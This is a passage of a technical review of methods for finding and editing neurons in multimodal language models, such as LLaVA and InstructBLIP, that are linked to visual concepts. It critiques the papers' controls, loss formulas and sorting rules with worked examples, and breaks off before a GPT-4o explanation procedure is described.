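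The published lists also contain copying errors. For one photograph of a motorcycle, the InstructBLIP entries repeat LLaVA's neurons and their scores to three decimal places. They also include neurons from layers 34, 36 and 39, although InstructBLIP's language model has only 32 layers.

### Adding noise to five neurons

To test whether the neurons affect the caption, Pan and colleagues added random noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate) to the output rows of the top five neurons for a noun. They did the same to five random neurons. LLaVA's original caption for one picture described a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. Adding noise to the "sky" neurons produced a fluent caption that no longer mentioned the sky. Adding noise to the "branches" neurons turned the caption into repetitions of the string "ameshupelagea", while adding noise to random neurons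 left it unchanged.

Pan and colleagues show five such pictures with 22 nouns in total. The noun disappears from the caption in 18 cases and remains in four ("building", "village", "street" and one case of "tree"). Random noise leaves all five captions unchanged.

The size of the noise makes this less impressive. LLaVA's output rows have 5,120 coordinates here, so the noise vector has a length of about 36. Weights in models like this are typically a few hundredths, so the noise was probably much larger than the original row. An active neuron then adds a large random vector to the stream every time the model writes a word. Random neurons are usually much less active and add less noise, so they are again a weak control. A fairer comparison would use equally active neurons that promote unrelated words.

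Pan and colleagues' data allow something close to this comparison, because they also added noise to the neurons for the other nouns in each picture. The effects are only partly specific. Noise in the "hat" neurons removes "hat" from the caption, but also turns "man" into "person". Noise in the "village" neurons leaves "village" in place and removes "valley" and "road".

LLaVA sometimes replaces the lost word with another description of the same object. With noise added to the "man" neurons, it writes "a person hanging from a tree branch". It similarly describes a field as "lush green countryside" and a tower as a "large, white building". In these cases the model evidently still has information about what is in the picture and has only lost its usual word for it.

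### The edit, step by step

Noise sometimes removed a word cleanly, which led Pan and colleagues to try replacing it with a chosen one. To turn "cat" into "clock", their procedure runs as follows:

1. Let the model caption a picture of a cat, and take the five neurons with the highest contribution scores for "cat". (Pan and colleagues used five for most images.)
2. For one of these neurons, record the activation $a$ and the output row $v$. Look up the output vectors $u_0$ of "cat" and $u_1$ of "clock".
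3. Start with a change $\Delta$ of zero, and adjust it by gradient descent to lower the loss below. The settings are 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 4.
4. Add the resulting $\Delta$ to the neuron's output row permanently, and repeat from step 2 for the next neuron.

$$\text{loss} = a\,\big[(v+\Delta)\cdot u_0-(v+\Delta)\cdot u_1\big]+\beta\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

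The bracket is the neuron's preference for "cat" over "clock", and the last term is meant to keep the edit small. The optimisation uses only four stored quantities per neuron and doesn't run the language model, so the edit is very fast. But it therefore doesn't check whether "clock" overtakes "cat" in the model's output, or whether the edit overshoots.

The gradient points along $u_1-u_0$ for every neuron, so the edit writes the same direction, "more clock, less cat", into all five rows, regardless of what they contained before. Each neuron serves only as a switch that adds this direction to the stream when it is active.

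### The size of the edit

The loss as printed has an odd property. Write $D$ for the length of $u_1-u_0$, and suppose the activation is positive. An edit of length $r$ in the best direction changes the loss by

$$r\,(\beta-aD).$$

This is linear in $r$. If $aD$ is below 4, every edit increases the loss, so the best choice is no edit. If $aD$ is above 4, a longer edit always reduces the loss, which has no minimum, so the edit's length depends on when the optimisation stops. Each step adds 0.001 × ($aD$ − 4) to the length, so 1,000 steps give an edit of length $aD$ − 4, and 2,000 steps would give twice that.

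A squared penalty, $\beta\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, would behave normally, with the minimum at $r=aD/2\beta$. With $D$ = 1.5, the two versions give these lengths:

| Activation | $aD$ | As printed, 1,000 steps | As printed, 2,000 steps | Squared penalty, 1,000 or 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |

The norm appears without a square in both the formula and the algorithm. The README of Pan and colleagues' released code, *MM Neurons*, documents scripts for preparing the data and finding the neurons but none for editing, so it does not show whether the program squared the norm. With a squared penalty, 1,000 steps at the paper's settings would come within 0.1 per cent of the minimum, so it is quite possible that the paper omits the square by mistake. If the printed version is right, the description of the result as an "optimal" change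 is wrong, and the number of steps controls the strength of the edit.

### Cats, clocks and birds

Before editing, LLaVA and InstructBLIP described one picture as "a white cat sleeping in a tree", and mPLUG-Owl2 wrote that the cat was on a tree branch. Pan and colleagues replaced "cat" with four other words:

| Target | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping on a tree branch |
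| clock | a white clock sitting on a tree stump | a white clock sleeping in a tree | a clock clocking in a tree trunk |
| iPhone | a white iPhone lying on a tree stump | a white iPhone 3Gs sitting on a tree stump | a white iPhone sitting on a tree branch |
| food | a white food in a tree | a white food sleeping in a tree | a white food food sleeping on a tree branch |

The edit puts the target word into all 12 captions. Some captions are good English, and others repeat the word or turn it into a verb. An edit that is too strong would be expected to cause repetition, because the edited neurons can stay active after the model has written "food" and promote "food" again.

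The edits were also tested on other pictures. LLaVA was edited on a photograph of a bird on a beach and then shown a pigeon in a puddle on a city street. It described a cat sitting in a puddle when the edit changed "bird" to "cat", and a horse in a pond when the edit changed "bird" to "horse". The caption for a photograph of a river with no bird stayed exactly the same under both edits. These results are encouraging, but they come from only one new picture with a bird and one without.

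The appendix adds 60 edits of LLaVA's captions for four more pictures. The target word appears in all 60 new captions, but in six of them only as part of a longer word, for example "waterlogged" for "water", "hallway" for "hall" and "sunny" for "sun". Changing "dog" to "bag" gives "a white bag bag bag", and changing "water" to "city" gives a bridge over "a large body of city". Other edits damage the rest of the description. When "bridge" is changed to "bed" for the picture of a bridge over water, the new caption describes a bed with a view of a bedroom and no longer mentions the water or the boat.

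### Does the model see a clock?

Editing neurons can make a model write "clock" instead of "cat" in its caption for an image of a cat in a tree. Most of the evidence suggests that the edit changes only the word the model outputs, and that the model still identifies the animal as a cat.

The edit often makes the new word more likely in whatever sense fits the sentence. If the edit had changed which object the model recognized, the word should have the intended meaning. When Pan and colleagues changed "butterfly" to "light", the output included "a light red flower" and light rain. When they changed "boat" to "horse", LLaVA described a horse-drawn carriage on the bridge. InstructBLIP's edited caption describes a clock asleep in the tree, which makes sense only if the model still has information about a sleeping animal.

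LLaVA's captions are harder to judge, because the rest of the sentence often adapts to the new object. For example, its caption describes the clock as sitting on a stump instead of sleeping. In an example from the published version, "a large, fluffy white dog" turns into a mouse with "a white face and brown body". But a language model chooses each word based on the ones before it, so changing a single word can alter everything after it. A simple control would be to give the unedited model the same picture, make it start with "a white clock", and see how it continues. If it also puts the clock on a stump, the edit changed only one word, and the rest of the caption followed from that word. Pan and colleagues report no such control.

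The edit could in principle affect more than the object named in the caption. The heatmaps indicate that the same neurons are active at the image tokens, so the edited rows also add the "more clock, less cat" direction there, and later layers can use it. The published results are all captions. Asking the edited model whether the picture contains a cat, or how many legs the white thing has, would help show whether this matters.

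The distinction matters for the uses that Pan and colleagues suggest, removing sensitive words and reducing hallucination. For sensitive words, changing only the word may be good enough. But their test shows that an edit that replaces "bird" in one picture's caption also replaces it in others, so an edit to stop captions from mentioning a hallucinated bird would probably also stop them from mentioning real ones.

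### Success rates and later versions of the edit

Pan and colleagues report no success rate for the edit in the main text or the appendix. They also report no control in which they edit random neurons, although they ran one for the noise experiment. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) had already included this control for a similar edit of facts in a text-only model. Changing about four chosen neurons updated a fact in a fair share of cases, but changing the same number of random neurons was not enough.

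The method also handles only one token at a time, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot target a name or longer word that spans several tokens. In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues identify the same limit in earlier methods for finding neurons and propose a way around it.

Actual rates come from a later paper that uses the same contribution score on text-only models. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called FiNE, which changes facts such as the host city of the next Olympic Games. FiNE replaces the linear loss with the negative log-probability of the new answer. The slope of this loss flattens as the probability approaches one, so nothing pushes the edit to grow without limit. However, the model has to run during the optimisation.

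They also added a penalty for repeating the new answer and excluded the last few layers from editing. When they allowed edits in the last layers of LLaMA-2, fluency dropped from 547.6 to 407.9 on a measure that falls when words repeat. The caption edits had no such restriction, and many of the edited neurons are in the last layers, which may account for some of the "food food" captions.

FiNE almost always produces the new answer. But when Pan, Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen neurons with random ones and optimised the edit in the same way, it still usually worked:

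| Model | New answer before editing (%) | Chosen neurons (%) | Random neurons (%) | Chosen, subject under another name (%) | Random, subject under another name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.5 | 99.8 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 60.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | 27.0 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| LLaMA-3 | 23.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 79.0 |

An optimiser can produce the right output by changing almost any neurons, if it may change them enough, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the original information. Editing the chosen neurons works better than editing others when the question refers to the subject by another name, which is stronger evidence that the contribution score finds something relevant. The corresponding test for the caption edits would be whether they still work on new pictures of the same object, with edits to equally active neurons as the control.

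FiNE's edits also had little effect on questions whose answers should change as a logical consequence of the new fact. LLaMA-2 scored 26.1 per cent on these before editing and 28.8 per cent after. It improved more on questions that require reasoning with the new fact, from 26.2 to 41.5 per cent. These results come from editing facts in text models rather than captions of pictures, but they show the same gap between making a model produce a new word and changing what it does with that word.

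Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, then applied FiNE to vision-language assistants. They changed facts about the people and things in pictures, which is a different task from renaming an object in a caption. With the picture present, the new answer appeared in 86.5 per cent of cases in InstructBLIP, 97.0 in LLaVA-1.5 and 92.3 in Qwen-VL. It appeared less often when they asked without the picture. The edits also had large side effects. Fu and colleagues compared the models' outputs before and after editing to measure how well unrelated knowledge was preserved. FiNE scored between 18 and 49 on this measure of similarity, where 100 means no change.

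## Other ways to find the neurons behind a described concept

Pan and colleagues' contribution score applies to one token at a time and counts only direct effects. Three later methods try to overcome one or both of these limits. The papers introducing them also compute the older scores on the same models, which gives some idea of how much the methods agree about which neurons matter.

### NAM and models that can draw

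*Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) studied GILL and NExT-GPT, two models that can produce images as well as text. In GILL, a CLIP encoder and a projector feed images into the language model OPT. A second projector passes OPT's final state to the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The NAM method gives each neuron one score for text output and another for image output. For the concept "dog", the neurons with the highest scores for writing the word are T-neurons, and those with the highest scores for generating an image of a dog are I-neurons. I-neurons differ from visual neurons because an I-neuron does not necessarily respond when the model receives an image of a dog.

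For text, NAM starts from the contribution score. It keeps a neuron's score only for the word that the neuron promotes most, and sets the score for every other word to zero. For images, it works as follows:

1. GILL draws a dog, and a segmentation model marks the part of the picture that shows the dog. This keeps the lawn, for example, from affecting the result.
2. The program Diffuser-Interpreter estimates how much each coordinate of OPT's final state affects the marked region. Fang and colleagues scale these estimates to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a vector $R$.
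3. The neuron's image score is $s = a\,(v\cdot R)$, where $a$ is its activation and $v$ is its output row.

Diffuser-Interpreter uses gradients, so Fang and colleagues' description of NAM as gradient-free is true only for the language model. The scaling in step 2 is also questionable because it leaves no negative values. If drawing a dog requires a low value in some coordinate, a neuron that lowers that coordinate gets a lower score for doing so.

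So far, both scores cover only direct effects. Fang and colleagues use high activation as a rough sign of indirect effects, and take the larger of two fractions as the final score:

$$\hat s_k=\max\left\{\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\ \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}\right\}$$

A very active neuron may well influence later layers, but its activation does not show which concept it influences. Suppose three neurons have direct scores of 3, 1 and 0 and activations of 2, 1 and 6. The first fraction, based on the scores, is 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second, based on the activations, is 0.02, 0.01 and 0.98. The third neuron ranks first, although it contributes nothing directly to the concept and might be just as active for any other picture.

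In tests with 1,000 COCO images, T-neurons and I-neurons were both mostly in the middle and high layers, and the two groups partly overlapped. Fang and colleagues conclude that a model uses different neurons to write about a thing and to draw it. They show the overlap only in a chart, but they also list the top neurons for six pictures, and the top T-neuron and the top I-neuron are the same for two of them, a horse and a bicycle. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the method, because the text score uses a word's output vector and the image score uses estimates from an image generator.

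NAM also does little better than activation alone. Fang and colleagues compared the words that GILL's T-neurons promote with captions of both the input and the output pictures. The average BERTScore was 0.640 for NAM, 0.624 for activation, 0.618 for the contribution score and 0.486 for gradient times activation. The reported spread for each of the first three is about 0.04 to 0.06.

### What NAM's editing test measures

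Fang and colleagues then edited the output rows of the I-neurons so that GILL would draw something else. To turn a dog into a cat, they looked for changes that move OPT's final state from its value for a dog to its value for a cat. They did the same with the neurons that other methods chose, and compared how large the changes had to be:

| Swap | NAM | Contribution score | Activation | Gradient × activation | Causal effect |
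|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy to girl | 0.350 | 0.362 | 0.390 | 0.502 | 0.726 |
| dog to cat | 0.255 | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.321 | 0.601 |
| cantaloupe to apple | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.401 | 0.493 |

They write that NAM needs nearly 15 per cent less change than the best alternative, but in these three swaps the advantage is only 1.5 to 3.3 per cent.

A small edit is also weak evidence that the neurons have anything to do with dogs. If $\Delta_k$ is the change to neuron $k$'s output row, the edit directly shifts the final state by $\sum_k a_k\Delta_k$. The smallest edit that produces a given shift $\delta$ has length

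$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}}.$$

Neurons that are twice as active therefore need an edit half as large, whatever they represent. This would explain why the three methods that favour active neurons did best. A random set of equally active neurons would be a good control, but the published comparison includes no random neurons. Fang and colleagues also give no success rate for the swaps.

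### Two filters and an erased object

Sato and Takagi looked for the neurons in MiniGPT-4 that respond to an object in the picture and affect the word for it. They used one filter for each condition.

For a photograph of a bear, Sato and Takagi made a copy in which software had painted over the bear to match its surroundings. The first filter keeps a neuron if its activation on at least one image token is higher for the original than for the copy by more than a threshold. The second filter keeps a neuron only if its gradient times its activation, calculated for the word "bear", exceeds another threshold. This excludes neurons that react to the bear's removal but have little influence on the word, such as those that respond only to a change in texture. Sato and Takagi set both thresholds by hand for each case.

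They tested the method on 90 COCO photographs, three for each of 30 objects. They used only photographs for which MiniGPT-4's caption named the object and stopped naming it once the object was gone. They then added random noise to the chosen neurons at the image tokens and checked two things: whether captions of pictures with the object stopped naming it, and whether captions of other pictures still named theirs. Averaged over all objects and noise levels, the results were:

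| Method | Target object missing from caption (%) | Other objects still named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 77.1 | 69.6 |
| Gradient score | 74.6 | 37.4 |
| Contribution score | 37.2 | 73.5 |

The two filters remove the target about as often as the gradient score does, but they damage other objects much less. The comparison with the painted-over picture probably accounts for most of this improvement, because the second filter is itself a gradient score. Sato and Takagi do not test either filter alone.

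The result for the contribution score is less informative. Pan and colleagues calculated their score at the position where the model picks its next word, but Sato and Takagi calculated it at the image tokens. Most of the neurons they found were in the final layer. No later layer processes the image tokens, so noise added to them in the final layer cannot change the caption.

Some captions changed as intended. A caption for a bedroom left out the bed but kept the wooden floor and large window. Other captions replaced the object with something else or became repetitive. The bear became "a large, dark-haired man" on the same rocks, and a caption about a pizza ended by repeating "cut up".

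The noise had a standard deviation of 40, 80 or 120, far above the published thresholds for the first filter, which are between 0.8 and 2.5. The test therefore does not show that the model relies on these neurons' normal activity to name the object.

### Concepts of several tokens

Both the gradient score and the contribution score need a target token, which is a problem for a concept like "fire hydrant". Wang and colleagues avoid needing one by measuring how a neuron's activation changes when the object is removed from the picture. They studied LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro, a model that can both process and generate images, on the 80 object categories of COCO.

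For each concept, they generated pictures with Stable Diffusion (200 in their cost estimate) and used its attention to find the patches that show the object. They replaced those patches with noise inside the assistant's image encoder. The assistant then captioned the original and altered versions, and they compared each neuron's average activation over the two captions. As a check, they used CLIP to measure how well the altered pictures matched the concept. The match fell substantially when they masked the object, but hardly changed when they masked the same number of random patches.

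One weakness is that the caption changes along with the picture. For one picture, LLaVA-NeXT wrote "a dog swimming in the water" before the change and "water with ripples" after it. A neuron may therefore score highly because the model is writing about a dog, even if the neuron does not respond to the picture. Wang and colleagues could separate the effect of the picture from that of the caption by running the model on both versions of the picture with the same caption.

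### Fuzzy membership

In a fuzzy set, each neuron has a degree of membership between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains a neuron or does not. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, so a neuron could have a membership of 0.8 in "dog" and 0.6 in "cat".

Wang and colleagues take the 100 neurons whose activation drops most for each picture. A neuron's stability $c$ is the share of pictures for which it is in this top 100, and its strength $s$ is a kind of average drop over those pictures. They multiply the two and rescale the products so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

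$$\mu=\frac{cs-\min(cs)}{\max(cs)-\min(cs)}$$

They describe $s$ as a geometric mean, but their formula takes the square root of an ordinary average. The choice can change the ranking. Here is an example with four pictures, in which each neuron's drop is the same whenever it makes the top 100:

| Neuron | Pictures in top 100 | Drop in activation | Product $cs$, as printed | Membership, as printed | Membership with geometric mean |
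|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 × 1.0 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 of 4 | 4.00 | 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0.36 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the printed formula, C ranks above B because it responds more reliably. With a geometric mean, B ranks level with A because it responds strongly to a single picture. Both versions give the top neuron a membership of 1 just because it ranks first, so a membership of 1 does not mean that the neuron is specific to the concept.

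Wang and colleagues keep the top 20 per cent of these neurons. This leaves an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT (0.17 per cent of the total) and 847 in Janus-Pro (0.26 per cent). If 601 neurons are 20 per cent, this implies that about 3,000 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT ranked in the top 100 for at least one picture of a typical concept, so the strongest neurons vary a lot from picture to picture.

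The method gives mixed results for longer names. The top neurons for "sports ball" in LLaVA-NeXT promote words such as "ball" and "throw". The top neurons for "traffic light" promote "sign", "exit" and the names of colours, which are related to traffic lights but not specific to them.

A fuzzy set represents a concept as a weighted list of neurons, but each weight comes from one neuron separately, so the weights do not show that the neurons work together. If removing a group of neurons did more damage than removing them one at a time would suggest, that would be evidence that they do.

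Wang and colleagues did find that the neurons matter as a group. Switching off fewer than 1 per cent of LLaVA-NeXT's neurons lowered its performance on questions about COCO images by about 10 per cent, while switching off as many random neurons made almost no difference. But the group also included neurons for question words such as "what" and "where", so it is unclear how much of the drop came from switching off the neurons for visual concepts. Amplifying the concept neurons in proportion to their membership raised accuracy on the VQA v2 question set only from 58.85 to 58.92 per cent.

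### Do the methods choose the same neurons?

No one seems to have published how many neurons these methods share when applied to the same assistant and picture, but the examples in the papers suggest that their top-ranked neurons rarely match. Fang and colleagues list the top neuron according to a gradient method, activation, a causal method and NAM for six pictures, once for text output and once for image output. In all 12 cases, the four methods rank four different neurons first. For the text about a horse, the words that the four neurons promote include "dog", "animals", "vehicles" and "horses" respectively. Comparing only the top neuron is a strict test, since two methods could share most of their top 100 neurons and still rank different ones first.

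Wang and colleagues give a similar example for "kite" in LLaVA-NeXT. The gradient method's top neuron is in layer 4 and promotes "flag", the contribution score's top neuron is in layer 31 and promotes "k" and "children", and the top neuron from their own method is in layer 21 and promotes "flight". Sato and Takagi found the same pattern of layers across all their objects in MiniGPT-4. The gradient score mostly selects neurons in the early layers, the contribution score in the final layer, and their two filters in the middle and later layers, so the lists cannot overlap much.

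Researchers have measured how much the neurons found by different methods overlap in text-only models. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of finding neurons for grammatical and semantic categories, using the top 10 to 50 neurons in a layer of 768. In BERT, two quite different methods shared up to 66 per cent of their neurons, while two that both work directly from activations shared at most 30 per cent. Random choices shared less than 3 per cent. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) also found that the top 100 neurons of three rankings overlapped more than they would by chance.

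These figures probably overstate how much the methods would agree in vision-language assistants. All the methods in these two studies select neurons whose activity is associated with a category, and none measures a neuron's effect on the output. They also select neurons from a single layer, so their selections cannot differ in depth.

### Why correct scores can disagree

Activation, gradient and direct contribution measure different things. In a toy model with three neurons, neuron C in an early layer drives neuron B in the last layer, and B's activation is always twice C's. Each unit of B's activation adds 1.5 to the score of "dog", while C has no direct effect on that score. Neuron A is active on every input but has no effect on the score. If C's activation is 1, B's is 2 and the score of "dog" is 3.

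| Neuron | Activation | Direct contribution | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Loss when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Activation ranks A first, direct contribution ranks B first and the gradient ranks C first, although every number in the table is correct. Gradient times activation gives B and C equal credit because the same effect passes through both. Their scores add up to 6, but the word's score is only 3. Comparing this picture with one that has no dog would rule out A, which is equally active for both pictures.

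The scores can also differ because a neuron's effect is not linear. In the earlier example, where a word score grows with the square of a neuron's value, gradient times activation gave 8 when the true effect was 4. Integrated gradients, which Fang and colleagues include in their comparison, give the correct 4 because they average the slope between zero and the neuron's actual value, then multiply that average by the value.

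The neurons a method finds can also depend on which token positions it scores and how it combines the scores. A neuron that detects a dog at an image patch need not be active when the model writes "dog", so a score read at one position can miss neurons that matter at another. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applied one gradient score with a fixed cut-off to a language model. It selected 729 neurons when it took each neuron's maximum score over the tokens, and 6 when it took the mean.

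In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) compared the methods on two assistants by switching off each method's top 1 per cent of neurons and measuring the relative drop in accuracy on questions about images. Their own method, HONES, selects neurons whose direct contribution to the answer falls when the experimenter disrupts important attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer.

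| Basis for choosing neurons | Drop in LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Drop in Qwen2.5-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.85 | 2.45 |
| How often the neuron is active | 11.33 | 5.00 |
| Mean activation | 6.82 | 22.05 |
| Direct contribution | 7.40 | 9.80 |
| Gradient | 20.80 | 24.50 |
| HONES | 27.30 | 36.50 |

The methods clearly find different sets of neurons, and the activation rule that works better in one assistant works worse in the other. The gradient method does more damage than direct contribution in both assistants, as expected if many important neurons act through later layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that scores with gradients worked better than activation alone, and that combining the two worked best. But a larger drop does not by itself show that a method is better at finding the neurons for a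 concept, since some of the drop may come from damage to language in general.

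## Sorting LLaVA's neurons into visual, text and multimodal types

The methods described so far start from a word or an object and look for the neurons associated with it. Xu and colleagues instead started with all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in the language model of LLaVA-1.5 7B and sorted them by whether they respond to image tokens, word tokens or both. The result depends a good deal on how they counted.

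### The sorting rule

Xu and colleagues used about 23,000 pairs from LLaVA's training data, each a COCO photograph with a detailed description. For each neuron, they recorded the activation at every image and word token, then kept the 50 pairs with the highest peak activation. They measured activation as the output of the activation function, which in LLaVA's gated blocks is the gate value rather than the full product.

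They then converted the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. A neuron's own highest activation becomes 10, and negative values become 0. Each of the 50 pairs goes through two tests:

- The neuron responds to the image if more than four image tokens have a value above 2.
- The neuron responds to the text if more than two word tokens have a value above 3.

A pair is a visual sample if the neuron responds only to the image, a text sample if it responds only to the text, a multimodal sample if it responds to both, and an unknown sample if it responds to neither. Xu and colleagues define the neuron's probabilities of being visual, text, multimodal or unknown as the shares of these four kinds of sample among the 50 pairs.

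As an example, take an invented neuron that responds to trains. If its highest activation is 8, an activation of 4 becomes 5 on the scale. Four of its 50 pairs might look like this:

| Photograph and description | Image tokens above 2 | Word tokens above 3 | Kind of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A train fills the frame, and the description mentions it once | 210 | 1 | visual |
| A train stands at a platform, and the description mentions it four times | 60 | 4 | multimodal |
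| A tiny train crosses a distant bridge, and the description mentions it three times | 3 | 3 | text |
| A toy train sits on a shelf, and the description mentions it once | 4 | 1 | unknown |

Suppose the 50 pairs are 31 visual, 4 text, 12 multimodal and 3 unknown samples. The four probabilities are then 0.62, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.06, so the neuron leans towards visual. But it responded to trains in all four rows of the table, in the picture and in the words. The rows differed in the size of the train and how often the description mentioned it.

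### Most neurons fit no type

Few neurons in LLaVA belong clearly to one type. Xu and colleagues count the neurons with a probability above 80 per cent:

| Type | Share of all neurons (%) | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4 | 19,000 |
| Text | 14.2 | 50,000 |
| Multimodal | 5.5 | 19,400 |
| Unknown | 5.7 | 20,100 |
| No type above 80 per cent | 69.2 | 243,800 |

About 69 per cent of the neurons fit no type at this level. Only a quarter are clearly visual, text or multimodal, since the unknown type just means that a neuron failed both tests most of the time. Xu and colleagues also assigned every neuron to its most probable type, however narrow the lead, and text came first, with the other three about equal. They are careful to call these neurons "text-prone" or "visual-prone". (Their own example of an uncertain neuron, with probabilities of 0.4 for visual and 0.1 for text,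 is labelled text-prone, which must be a slip.)

So the three names describe the ends of a range, not three separate populations of neurons in LLaVA's language model. Researchers who select "the visual neurons" therefore have to choose a cutoff.

Among the clear cases, one multimodal neuron is active on the patches that show doughnuts and on the words for them, and another does the same for ties. Xu and colleagues also show multimodal neurons that seem to respond to what is happening in the picture. In a photograph of zebras, the active patches are on the animals and the active words include "walking", "running" and "standing". One of the text neurons responds to the first word of each sentence, a feature unrelated to the picture.

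A visual neuron in the first layer responds to trains. Only one round of attention comes before that layer's feed-forward block, so the image encoder and the projector must have done most of the processing needed to recognise a train. This agrees with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens are often interpretable as soon as they enter the language model.

### Early layers and late layers

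For each type, Xu and colleagues took the 3 per cent of neurons with the highest probability of belonging to it, about 10,000, and looked at which layers they were in. Visual and text neurons are common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones. Multimodal neurons are more common in the late layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first processes pictures and words separately and then combines them.

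That is a natural reading, but the pattern could also arise if neurons in late layers are simply active on more tokens. A neuron that is active on many tokens of every kind will pass both tests and count as multimodal, whether or not it combines pictures and words. Xu and colleagues do not report how activity varies with depth, so their data can't rule out this explanation.

Choosing neurons differently also changes the depth at which they are found. Fu and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to an answer and found LLaVA's modality-specific neurons mostly in the deeper layers. Contribution scores favour late layers anyway, so both results can be right.

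Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL 2.5, which has a different image encoder and language model, and report similar trends. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to LLaVA. The doubts about the counting rule remain, because they would apply to both models in the same way.

### What the shares depend on

The rule uses two activation thresholds and two minimum token counts. Xu and colleagues don't explain why they chose these values or report results for others. In the train example, suppose that ten of the 31 visual samples have exactly two words with activations above 3. If the rule required two such words instead of three, those ten samples would become multimodal. The neuron would then have 21 visual and 22 multimodal samples, and would change from visual-prone to multimodal-prone.

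The 80 per cent cut is another choice. A lower one would of course leave fewer neurons without a type.

A more serious problem is that a picture has many more tokens than its description. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for a picture, while a detailed description has about 120. Five image tokens are therefore 0.9 per cent of the picture, while three word tokens are 2.5 per cent of the text. This makes the image test easier to pass, as does its lower activation threshold.

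To see how much this could matter, imagine a neuron with no preference whatsoever. It exceeds the threshold at random on a fixed share of tokens, the same for pictures and words. With 576 image tokens and 120 word tokens, the rule would sort its samples like this:

| Tokens above threshold (%) | Visual (%) | Text (%) | Multimodal (%) | Unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 60 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
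| 3 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

A neuron with no preference for either modality is classified as unknown, visual or multimodal depending only on how active it is. These percentages should not be applied to LLaVA directly, because real neurons' activations cluster on objects instead of falling at random, and Xu and colleagues chose the 50 pairs by their peaks. But it is clear enough that the rule favours "visual" over "text". Text neurons are nevertheless the largest clear group in LLaVA, so their lead is probably real, and a fairer rule might well find more of them.

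Clustering also biases the sorting against multimodal neurons. A dog can easily cover 50 patches, but a description may mention it only once or twice. A neuron that responds perfectly to dogs in pictures and to the word "dog" would pass the image test, fail the text test and count as visual. One could correct for this by comparing the neuron's average activation on the dog patches with its average on the word, instead of counting tokens.

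The scaling also changes what "unknown" means. Xu and colleagues describe unknown neurons as responding weakly to both kinds of token, and suggest that they may be redundant or poorly trained. However, activations are scaled to each neuron's own maximum, so every neuron reaches 10 somewhere. A neuron that reaches 10 on a single word in each description and is otherwise inactive fails both tests every time. It is classed as "unknown" because it responds to very few tokens, but it could just as well be one of the most selective neurons in the model. The scaling also means that a neuron whose raw activations never exceed 0.1 could count as clearly visual.

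### Only text that describes the picture

All the text in the experiment describes the accompanying photograph, so "text neuron" is a narrower term than it sounds. LLaVA's language model can also write code, do arithmetic and answer in other languages, but a neuron that handles one of these would respond little to descriptions of COCO photographs. The rule would still scale its highest activation to 10 and give it a type based on that weak activity. A polysemantic neuron that responds to zebras in pictures and to Python code in text would look purely visual.

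Attention also makes the multimodal neurons harder to interpret, because by the time the model processes the word "doughnuts" in a description, it has already brought information from the picture to that position. A neuron that is active there may be responding to the word, to the information from the picture, or to both. Separating these possibilities requires running the model on the same sentence without a picture, and then with a picture of something else. If the neuron is still active on "doughnuts" when the photograph shows a beach, it responds to the word. Xu and colleagues did not run this test, so some of their multimodal neurons may respond only to visual information, at both image and text positions.

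Activations at the image tokens don't have this problem when the picture comes before the text.

### Explanations written by GPT-4o

Labeling a neuron as visual does not tell us what it responds to, and LLaVA's 352,256 neurons are too many to inspect by hand. Xu and colleagues therefore automated the work with a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Using only that explanation, another run of GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on text. The explanation's score measured how well the predicted activations matched the actual ones.

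For LLaVA, the procedure runs as follows:

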